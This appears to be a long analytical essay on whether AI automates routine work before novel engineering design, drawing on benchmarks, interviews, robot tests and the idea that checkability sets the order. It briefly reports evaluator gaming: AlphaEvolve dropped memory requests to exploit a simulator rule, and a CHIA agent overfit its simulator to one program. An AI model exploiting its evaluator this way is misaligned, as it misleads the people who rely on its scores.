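People's scores on the ten-noun test correlate with their performance on other creativity tasks, such as writing and problem-solving, which is why researchers tried the test on models. There is less evidence linking creativity tests to real achievement. When Mark Runco and colleagues followed up people who had taken Torrance's test 50 years earlier, the scores correlated moderately with personal achievement but not with public achievement, which would include a successful invention.

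A link that holds for people may also fail for programs. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) classifies the ten-noun test as purely divergent thinking, which means ranging widely over possibilities. Once an engineer has a concept, most of the remaining work is convergent, which means narrowing the possibilities down to an answer that fits. A person who is good at one kind of thinking may well be good at the other, but a program can list widely varied nouns and still be unable to work out what size a bolt should be.

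Ratings of whole ideas are better evidence, but they can change once somebody tries the ideas. Si and colleagues had warned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed having researchers carry the ideas out. In 2025 they had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours turning one idea into a small project. When reviewers scored the ideas again, the AI ideas dropped much more than the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

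In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (September 2026), Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp had language models choose the components for a four-rotor drone and for a small robot that follows a line on the floor. None of the 30 attempts produced a design that was feasible when the researchers checked it against an explicit engineering model of the robot.

A quadcopter designed from a plausible list of parts may not fly. Four motors that each lift 5 newtons can raise about 2 kilograms. If the frame, motors and electronics weigh 1.4 kilograms and the designer adds a 700-gram battery for a long flight, the craft weighs 2.1 kilograms and cannot take off. Each part is a reasonable choice on its own, and a judge with nine seconds to assess the design would probably approve it.

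Wilhelm and colleagues then had the language models write down the physical relationships, the rules about which parts fit together and the objectives. People could inspect and correct these before an ordinary optimisation program searched for designs. Every design it returned was feasible under the written model, and no other design in the search space was better on one objective without being worse on another. The language models evidently contained useful engineering knowledge, but they did not apply all of it at once when they produced a finished design directly.

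One objection to the human ratings is that language models write clear, confident prose, which judges may mistake for quality. Si and colleagues hid the source of each idea and controlled for confounding differences. Their results also don't fit the objection well, since polished prose should have raised the AI's feasibility ratings too, and those were lower than the ratings for human ideas. The risk of a misleading score is greater on the alternative uses task, because a model can list a hundred uses in the time a person needs for ten, and adding up originality points over the whole list favors longer lists.

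Another objection is that the test items were in the training data. Psychologists have asked people to list uses for a brick for more than half a century, and a model may have been trained on many published answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about unusual objects or by setting new research problems, which have no published answers. But nobody outside the companies can check what a commercial model was trained on. The only way to rule out memorisation completely is to train a model on text that predates the answer.

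### Hassabis's 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily reported that Hassabis would accept success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

In Boden's terms, general relativity is transformation. Newton treated gravity as a force between bodies, while Einstein treated it as the curvature of space and time. The planet Mercury shows why a search for better scores might not have got there. Its oval orbit slowly turns, by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit, in radians, as

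6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury's average distance a is 57.9 million kilometres, and e, which measures how stretched the orbit is, is 0.206. These values give 0.0000005 radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall matched Mercury's observed orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. An evaluator that checked only Mercury would have given this change a perfect score. A search loop would probably have found it long before it found relativity, much as evolutionary coding agents often improve their results by tuning numbers.

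In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) bases an argument about language models on this scarcity of data. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (inferring a rule from many cases) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce an axiom, so the decisive step was abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductions from Einstein's assumptions, but calls it "structurally incapable" of reaching those assumptions itself. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes grounding AI in physically consistent simulations of the world.

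The word "structurally" is stronger than the evidence supports. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports evidence on both sides. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each. But when AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress. The AI had introduced small new abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the literature.

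Hassabis's 1911 cut-off also makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, in 1907. Both would be in the system's training data, so part of the work toward general relativity would already be done. A 1904 cut-off would be much stricter.

People have begun to try tests like this on small models. According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained one, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, and its answers imitated the phrasing of old physics books without showing any grasp of how the phenomena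 were connected.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Some later information still got in, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, because some documents carry wrong dates or have modern introductions. Scanning errors also made training less efficient. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Even with better scans, an English-only collection would leave out most of the papers Einstein relied on, which were in German.

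These problems make either outcome hard to interpret, because a model might succeed thanks to a textbook that leaked into its training data, or fail only because it was small. Talkie is well below the level of the original ChatGPT, and the team estimates that it could collect enough old text to reach about that level. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text, so a fair test of today's strongest methods may not be possible until models can learn far more from each page.

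Levine and colleagues also suggest a test that bears more directly on engineering, in which a model tries to arrive at inventions patented after its cut-off, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter (1935) or Chester Carlson's xerography (1942), the process behind the photocopier. Carlson gave a plate an electric charge, used light to remove the charge wherever the page was white, and let powder stick to the rest. Before 1931, physicists already knew about static charge and materials that conduct electricity when lit, so inventing xerography meant combining known ideas, which is a lower bar than relativity. It would still be novel engineering design, and an engineer could build whatever the model proposed and see whether it copied a page.

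## Routine work: drawings, freelance projects and jobs

Knowing whether AI could have invented the photocopier would answer only half of the question. Novel design can be the last task AI masters only if AI masters routine work first, so it also matters how well AI now traces floor plans, checks drawings, enters part numbers and makes coffee.

### Paid freelance projects

The most direct test uses jobs that somebody has already paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including computer-aided design (CAD) and architecture, but exclude physical labour and anything that requires talking to the client.

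An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. For each project, three reviewers compare its files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This standard is strict, because an agent gets no credit for a floor plan that is nine-tenths right.

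When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, or 99 of the 240 projects. For comparison, it reported 21.3 per cent for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

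Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. By mid-2026 the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had also added a second agent that played a demanding client and sent the work back for correction. The $150 budget is close to the $200 that the median client paid a person.

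Scale Labs found the first successes mostly in creative work, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements, which the old forecasts would not have suggested. Report writing and data retrieval were also on the list. Many of the failures were clerical, involving tasks as routine as sending a client a file that opens. About 36 per cent of the failed projects were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and about 18 per cent had corrupt or empty files or the wrong format. In roughly 15 per cent the work was inconsistent, as when a house changed its design between one view and the next.

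Completing a project to an acceptable standard is still far from doing a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests, including OpenAI's GDPval, and pointed out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the right files.

### Drawings and 3D models

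Two of the published projects come close to an engineer's work. In one, the client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a pointed oval stone instead of a rectangular one. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety called its rounded prongs, the claws that hold the stone, low-effort. The other project was to produce a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned land-registry plan, photographs and measurements. Each newer model drew more accurate plans. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was bare and misshapen. The Center judged that none of Fable 5's sample deliverables would pass as finished work.

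The Center also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human reviewers passed 6.25 per cent. Spotting the fake bathroom meant opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry, which takes the skill with professional software that the agents lacked when they did the work. So in mid-2026, checking a drawing against a brief, which many people would call the routine part, was no easier for AI than producing the drawing.

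Human engineers also find inspection tedious. For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed a manager at a defence contractor whose engineers check every dimension on every drawing before releasing it to the factory. The rules are well defined, and Edwards and colleagues consider the task a good candidate for automation. They also report that AI systems still struggled with three-dimensional geometry, as MIT's student engine teams found that spring.

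Newer models have narrowed that gap. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5 per cent on BenchCAD 2.1, a public 3D benchmark. Diode Computers built working prototypes of a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a voice-assistant hub from the model's designs. The model chose the components, laid out the circuit boards and wrote the firmware (the software built into a device). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the devices as designed from scratch. They are familiar kinds of product, so they don't suggest novel engineering design, though few people would call the work clerical.

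| Task | Routine? | How far AI had got |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a drawing before release | Yes | Engineers still did it by hand in early 2026 |
| Redrawing a scanned floor plan with dimensions | Mostly | Better with each model, but not fit for a client in mid-2026 |
| Changing the stone in an existing ring | Partly; the new setting must hold a different shape | Good picture, crude prongs in mid-2026 |
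| Designing the electronics of a speakerphone | Partly; the product is familiar, but somebody must choose the parts | Working prototype in November 2026 |

The least clerical task in the table is the one with a working result. The comparison is loose, partly because the speakerphone came from a newer model. Also, Diode's prototypes are three selected demonstrations, while reviewers scored the freelance projects whether or not they succeeded.

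### What engineers want to hand over

Edwards and colleagues provide the best support for the old view that AI will master routine work before novel design. They held 33 interviews at 28 companies: six large enterprises, including NASA and GE Vernova, 14 small or medium-sized firms, five AI developers and three makers of design software. They asked what AI was useful for, what it might do next and what barriers it faced. Most interviewees expected the first gains in structured, repetitive, high-volume work.

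In one of their examples, a defence contractor receives requirements documents of 50 to 1,000 pages, and an engineer has to turn them into a matrix showing how each mechanical requirement affects the electronics, the battery and the software. In another, an engineer at a small electronics manufacturer types component descriptions into the company's database and compares old and new versions of a design. A NASA engineer estimated that documents, compliance checks and reports took a quarter of the time on a sample project. In safety-critical work, companies let AI make suggestions and have an experienced engineer decide. Edwards and colleagues expect AI to move in stages from low-stakes tasks to more demanding work as people learn to trust it.

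That is an expectation about what companies will adopt, not a measurement of what AI can do, and it comes from people recruited through professional contacts and referrals. Most of the companies did not yet use fully autonomous agents, and interviewees described plenty of routine work that nobody had automated. Some government road inspectors still recorded defects with pen and paper, and several crews might visit the same pothole to confirm it was there. Four of the five contract manufacturers had written their own scripts for repetitive jobs, but one firm's scripts had become hard to maintain because their author had quit and left few notes.

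The main obstacle was data. The chief executive of Alloy Specialties, which machines aerospace parts, said, "It's not the [AI] tools that are the problem. It's the dataset." Defence and aerospace firms keep many files on networks cut off from the internet, so the strongest models, which run in the cloud, can't be used on them. Other records sit in scattered systems and in formats that software reads badly. Machine shops and most component suppliers offer no way to get a price through software. Some of the most useful knowledge is in the heads of people about to retire.

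These obstacles don't make the tasks hard. A model may be able to compare two versions of a drawing but not be allowed to open them. The interviews therefore support "routine first" as a description of what companies intend to buy, but also give reasons why automating routine work inside companies may take longer than those intentions suggest.

### Thousands of written tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured ability more broadly in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET, the American database that Frey and Osborne also used, and kept only tasks that are at least partly text-based. They had language models do the tasks and collected over 17,000 ratings from people with experience in the jobs. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A score of 7 or more, meaning usable without edits, counted as success.

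In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on about 50 per cent of tasks that take a person three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was about 65 per cent. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A 60 per cent success rate is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1, and making a task ten times longer multiplied the odds by about 0.73, which gives

1.5 × 0.73 ≈ 1.1 to 1, or about 52 per cent

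Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. They contrast it with a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one group of tasks, then move on to the next. Frey and Osborne expected something like two such waves with a long lull between them, but these results don't look like that. Success ranged from 47 per cent for legal work to 73 per cent for the written side of installation and repair, so models did better at some kinds of work than others but often succeeded at every kind.

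The failure rate, however, halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, going from 35 failures in 100 to one would take just over five halvings, or roughly 12 to 16 years. Mertens and colleagues project 80 to 95 per cent success by 2029 and near-perfect work several years later, and call this a fast scenario. But the newest models in their survey were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index since then suggests that progress has been faster. If the last few errors are still slow to disappear, that would hold AI back most in routine work, because errors in a ledger are harder to catch than failed designs.

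Other measurements of task length give different results. In the January 2026 report of its Economic Index, which analyses how people use Claude, Anthropic found that success falls as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, it doesn't. Part of the difference may be that Claude's users choose which tasks to bring to it. The Anthropic report also names data entry keyers and database architects as occupations in which Claude can do a large part of the job. Frey and Osborne would have predicted the first, but the second is a design job.

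Use of Claude has also spread across many occupations. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that people in 49 per cent of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 per cent in early 2025. In about half of the conversations, people handed a task over completely, and in slightly more than half they worked on something with the model.

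AI models cannot yet do complete jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of Epoch AI's own recurring work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the scoring guide. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

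### Jobs

If routine work was automated first, employment might show it. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with what happened to 70 American occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's risk score | Occupations | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% |
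| Moderate (0.30 to 0.699) | 18 | −6% |
| Low (under 0.30) | 16 | +8% |

The direction is roughly what Frey and Osborne predicted, and some of the biggest losses were in typical routine jobs. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and switchboard operators by 47 per cent. Because each occupation counts equally in the averages, one outlier, a 131 per cent rise in the number of fashion and other models, raises the high-risk average. Without that occupation, the average falls from −3 to about −6 per cent, level with the moderate group.

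But this is weak evidence about AI. The period includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues make no claim about causes. The number of roofers' helpers fell by 42 per cent, though chatbots can't do their physical work. The 70 occupations came from lists of those most and least suited to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so they don't represent the whole economy, and none of them involves designing machines. The number of mathematicians, whom Frey and Osborne considered very safe from automation, fell by 16 per cent.

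Customer service has shrunk much more slowly. Much of the work follows a script, yet Broady and colleagues count only 7 per cent fewer customer service representatives in 2024 than in 2019. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots like it can have affected only about the last two years of that period. The hard part to automate was understanding what an annoyed customer was saying, because nobody could write down the rules for doing that.

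Demand for freelance writing fell early, although Frey and Osborne had given writers and authors an automation risk of 0.038, among the lowest on their list. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that demand on online marketplaces had dropped by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Salaried jobs have been affected less, and Broady and colleagues count 4 per cent more writers in 2024 than in 2019. American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, but in Denmark the effects on workers were smaller than 1 per cent. Clients are also buying new kinds of work, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

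Employment figures fit the assumption better than test results do, but they don't measure mastery. A company can replace a call centre worker with a chatbot that fails one call in ten if a person handles the failed calls. It can make that decision based on cost, long before the chatbot has mastered the job.

### Robots and manual work

The popular old prediction, which Altman recalled, was that AI would replace physical labour first, and it has held up badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places not arranged for them. On 28 November 2026 a test called Robots' Last Exam opened to the public with ten real workplace scenes, including making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), Fable 5.2, which designed the working speakerphone,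 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored zero on physical manipulation.

The economists' version holds up better here. A coffee recipe is easy to write down, but the grip that keeps a wet cup from slipping is not, so most of the barista's skill is non-routine by the 2003 definition. Autor, Levy and Murnane also classed driving through city traffic as non-routine, but driving is the exception among manual tasks, because Stanford HAI reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment.

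Language models usually control a robot by writing code for it. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which each model gets five practice attempts at a task with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Code works well for deciding what to do next but badly for reacting. *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (机器最前线, 2026) explains that a robot hand has to correct its grip 20 to 100 times a second to hold on to a slipping object, while Fable 5.2 revises its plan only once or twice a second. When a language model guided a real arm through a board game, the pieces fell or landed off target 14 times.

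Simulations overstate the models' ability for the same reason. On RoboDojo, a simulated test with two robot arms, Fable 5.2 completed 64.9 per cent of tasks, up from 27.6 for its predecessor, but the simulation has no dust or awkward reflections. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on a version with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, so hiring a person would be much cheaper.

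Progress is fast, though. Playground tracks five robot benchmarks, and the share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Part of the gain comes from better coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than expected from its coding scores. Playground suspects that the models' developers have begun training them for robot work, but can't yet confirm it.

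Specialised systems are improving on the part that language models do worst. 机器最前线 reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learns a new movement from five human demonstrations and then succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average, but that nobody has yet properly combined such a fast controller with a good planner. If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground projects that the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

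## What decides which tasks AI masters first

A computer-designed antenna flew in space in 2006, and 20 years later the strongest language models scored zero at making coffee. Novelty can't explain that order, since designing the antenna was the more novel task. The table compares the main cases on features that might explain it.

| Case | Novelty | Who set the goal | Evaluator | Cost of one test | Built? | In use? |
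|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA antenna, 2006 | New shape | Mission engineers | Simulation, then prototypes | One simulation | Yes | Flew in 2006 |
| Princeton amplifier, 2023 | New shape | Researchers | Surrogate model, then full simulation | Milliseconds for the surrogate | Yes | None reported |
| GNoME crystals, 2023 | New compounds without a use | Researchers | Surrogate model, then quantum calculation | Computing time | 736 match samples made elsewhere | None reported |
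| Google's scheduling rule, 2025 | Better version of a known kind of rule | Google's engineers | Automatic score | Computing time | Yes, as software | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | New proof | Mathematicians | Lean | Computing time | Proof complete | Not applicable |
| ArchAgent's cache rules, 2026 | Small change to known rules | Researchers | Processor simulator | Up to an hour in the search, over 12 hours for long runs | No | No |
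| Frostbite processor, 2026 | Old principle, new kind of processor | Architect Labs | Software model, then chip layout | Computing time | No | No |
| LEAP 71's rocket engines, 2024–26 | New shapes | The company | Test firing | A new engine, about every four weeks | About 20 | No flights reported |
| MIT students' jet engines, 2026 | None | Professors | Test firing | Weeks of waiting for parts | Two ran | No |
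| Paid freelance projects, 2026 | Little | Clients | Three human reviewers | Three people's time | Best agent passed 99 of 240 | Test copies only |
| Hardest real-robot tasks, 2026 | None | Test designers | Whether the robot finishes | About 30 minutes and $115 per completed task | Real robots | No |

Novelty doesn't correlate with success in these cases. The two designs put to practical use were a strange antenna and a modest scheduling rule, and both came from search loops with an automatic evaluator. The tasks at the bottom of the table involve little or no novelty, but each attempt needs people, parts or a robot.

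This comparison is biased because researchers choose problems for AI partly by whether they can score the answers. Published successes will therefore mostly involve tasks that are easy to check, whatever the true cause of AI's success. The freelance projects are better evidence because their testers paid for human reviewers and did not need work that a program could score.

### Cheap checking

The leading explanation is that AI masters tasks roughly in the order of how easily and reliably someone can check the results. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) presents this as an update of the old theory about automating routine work. In the 1980s, forecasters should have asked whether someone could specify a task as simple steps, as with typing or bookkeeping, because people had to write those steps into a program. Neural networks learn by practice, so forecasters should now ask whether a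 network can practise the task. That requires an environment where it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one.

Jason Wei, another AI researcher, made a similar argument. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) starts from the fact that some answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easily people can train AI on a task depends on how well the task meets five conditions:

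1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank many solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

NASA's antenna search came close to meeting all five criteria, because engineers agreed on the radiation pattern they wanted and a simulator could score any wire design against it. Redrawing a client's bathroom plan fails most of them, because clients differ about what looks good and checking the work takes a skilled reviewer.

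Easy work can also be hard to check. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Bookkeeping is often like this. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 ledger entries and gets 99 per cent of them right. Finding the ten wrong ones means checking all 1,000, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. A simulator could score 1,000 antennas in that time unsupervised. So AI can be better at a kind of invention than at a kind of clerical work, even if the invention is much harder for people.

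Checks can help a model improve during training, as it practises on tasks whose results can be checked. Karpathy writes mainly about this use. Checks can also guide a program's search for an answer while it does the job. The antenna program had no training, and it succeeded because it could use a simulator to decide which wires to keep. Wei points out that AlphaEvolve can overfit without harm when it works on one unsolved problem, because it needs only one answer that passes.

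Karpathy says AI progress lags on creative tasks, strategic tasks and tasks that need common sense. Judging by the table, creative tasks seem to lag only when nobody can score the results. For example, engineers can measure the error rate of a novel equaliser for a radio receiver, but there is no such measure for a novel brand image.

Wei's law applies only to easily checked tasks that are "possible to solve", and it sets no date by which AI will solve them. In 1969, anyone could check a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, but nobody found one with 48 multiplications for more than 50 years. When checking is easy, AI can fail many times, but its proposals must still be good enough for one to succeed with the resources available.

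### What one success costs

If each proposal has the same chance of success, the average number needed is 1 divided by that chance. The expected cost of one working design is therefore

(cost of a proposal + cost of a test) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a proposal costs $0.10, a simulation costs $0.01 and one design in 1,000 works. These are invented figures, but they show the scale of the effect. One success costs

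($0.10 + $0.01) ÷ 0.001 = $110

If the test is an engine firing that costs $20,000, the same search costs

($0.10 + $20,000) ÷ 0.001 ≈ $20 million

A better language model that made proposals free would save $100 in each case, which is most of the cost of the antenna-like search but a negligible share of the engine's.

The formula also shows how companies can afford to develop engines. If nine designs in ten work, each success costs about $22,000, even though each test is still expensive. LEAP 71 is closer to this case because its engineers put so much knowledge into Noyron's rules that most of its engines ran. Physical engineering has always depended on raising the chance of success before building anything, usually through simulation.

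### Errors in the test

A simulation can be wrong, and when good designs are rare a small error rate has a large effect. Take the same 1,000 proposals with one good design among them. The simulation passes the good one, but it also passes 1 per cent of the 999 bad ones, or about ten. Eleven designs pass and only one works:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 999) ≈ 9 per cent

The team then needs about 11 engine firings on average to get a working engine, which costs about $220,000. That is far less than $20 million, but about 2,000 times the cost of the simulated search. Cutting the share of bad designs that pass the simulation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of good designs among those that pass to 50 per cent and lower the cost to about $40,000. Making the simulation free would save about $10. When a physical test follows the simulation, the simulation's accuracy matters far more than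 the cost of running it.

The calculation assumes that errors are random. But a search loop makes errors worse, because it keeps whatever scores well, including designs that score well by mistake. In an early ArchAgent experiment, AlphaEvolve exploited a badly enforced rule in the simulator by dropping memory requests, which made the simulated processor look faster.

In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how evaluator quality affects a real engineering job. CHIA is a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, that connects AI models to chip-design tools. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote an open-source processor called BOOM to shorten its critical path, using timing results from a free 130-nanometre process. In less than five days, and for $202 in model fees, it raised the clock speed from about 47 to 95 megahertz, while the work done per clock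 cycle fell by only 3 per cent.

The researchers had also run every version through a commercial 16-nanometre process without telling the agent. They couldn't use this process to guide the search, because its owner's secrets must not go to a public AI model. The agent's first change shortened the critical path on the commercial process by about 70 per cent, but none of its later changes helped. A search can therefore appear to make steady progress on the available evaluator when most of its gains are specific to that evaluator.

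In another CHIA experiment, the agent adjusted a fast simulator to imitate BOOM. After 202 rounds, the simulator's timing was within 3 per cent of BOOM's on the 36 small programs used for development and within 7 per cent on hidden ones. Part of the gap came from overfitting. In one round, the agent set a threshold to suit the inner loop of a single program, and the simulator's accuracy on a hidden program got much worse.

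Halfway through that experiment, the researchers gave the agent a tool, which they had written in an hour, for testing its own changes. The average cost of a round rose from about $6 to $20, but many more rounds led to an improvement. By the formula above, spending more on tests is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success enough.

Cui and colleagues also had an agent add sets of standard instructions to the processor, which is closer to routine work. It needed one to six rounds and $5 to $46 in model fees. Even though the agent was usually right within a few tries, checking the result against a trusted simulator took between half and two thirds of all the machine time.

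Checking AI's work is still difficult in many fields. According to a commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly, verification may prove harder than training the models. The software researcher Martin Monperrus gives the example of scientific publishing, which lacks automatic checks. AI can write a paper in minutes, but reviewers need hours for each submission. Wei argues that people can often make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, as the Princeton group did when it trained its surrogate model. The order of automation therefore depends partly on which evaluators people choose to build.

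### Rival explanations

Scarce training data would also explain much of the order. Language models have seen enormous amounts of code but few complete aircraft designs. This explanation fits the MIT contest, where AI was useful for comparing textbook layouts but poor at drawing exact parts. It fits the antenna badly, because the program that designed it didn't learn from examples, and neither does topology optimisation. When proposals are easy to evaluate, the evaluations can also supply the missing data, as when GNoME trained on its own quantum calculations. So data mostly affects the chance that a proposal works, and it matters most for tasks like engine building, where a team can tolerate few failures.

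Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that adult reasoning is easier for computers than the perception and movement of a small child. He argued that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting movement and very little time on abstract thought. The paradox predicted the coffee result, which a simple version of the checking explanation doesn't, since anyone can see whether a cup of coffee is on the counter. Practising is harder than checking, because a real robot is slow and someone has to clean up after its failed attempts. That fits Karpathy's condition about making many attempts, and it may be why language models do so much better with simulated robot arms. But it doesn't explain everything, because a language model that reacts too slowly to hold a slipping cup will drop it however much it has practised.

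The paradox explains little of the rest of the table. It can't explain why agents sent freelance clients corrupt files, or why designing a processor was easier for AI than redrawing a bathroom.

Polanyi's remark and the 2003 theory suggest that AI will master creative design near the end, because it depends on unwritten knowledge. The antenna search and Noyron's written rules weaken that prediction. But unwritten knowledge still causes trouble when the evaluator needs it and doesn't have it. A client may not mention that the bathroom door must open outwards, or a simulator may leave out how a supplier's parts actually fit. The design then passes every test but is still wrong. Seen this way, unwritten knowledge is one of the main reasons checks are unreliable.

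The most serious objection is that AI didn't do the inventing, and that the novelty in the table came from recombining old ideas or from the people who framed the problem. A lot of evidence supports this, including the older mathematics behind Frostbite, the Princeton group's choice of a tile grid and the gains from restating one of AlphaEvolve's problems.

Part of this objection sets a standard that human engineers would fail too, since they also recombine old ideas. The part about framing is stronger, because people set the goal in every row of the table. But they also set the goal for the freelance projects and the coffee, so framing can't explain why AI did better on one than on the other. Still, since people set the goals, nothing in the table is an example of AI inventing something from start to finish on its own.

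### AI that designs AI

Designing AI systems is also engineering, and some of it is novel, because researchers invent new training methods as well as making models larger. It is a good test of the idea that AI first masters tasks whose results are easy to check, because some of the work has clear scores and some depends on judgement.

After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the non-profit AI evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when models from other companies were included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent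 of the current acceleration to AI help. The public can see only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

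Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If the supply of computing for experiments doesn't speed up, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra suggests the figure today may be about ten, because each new discovery is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. The model is rough, but it has the same structure as the engine example. Thinking and coding ten times as fast makes discovery only about three times as fast, because the experiments still have to run.

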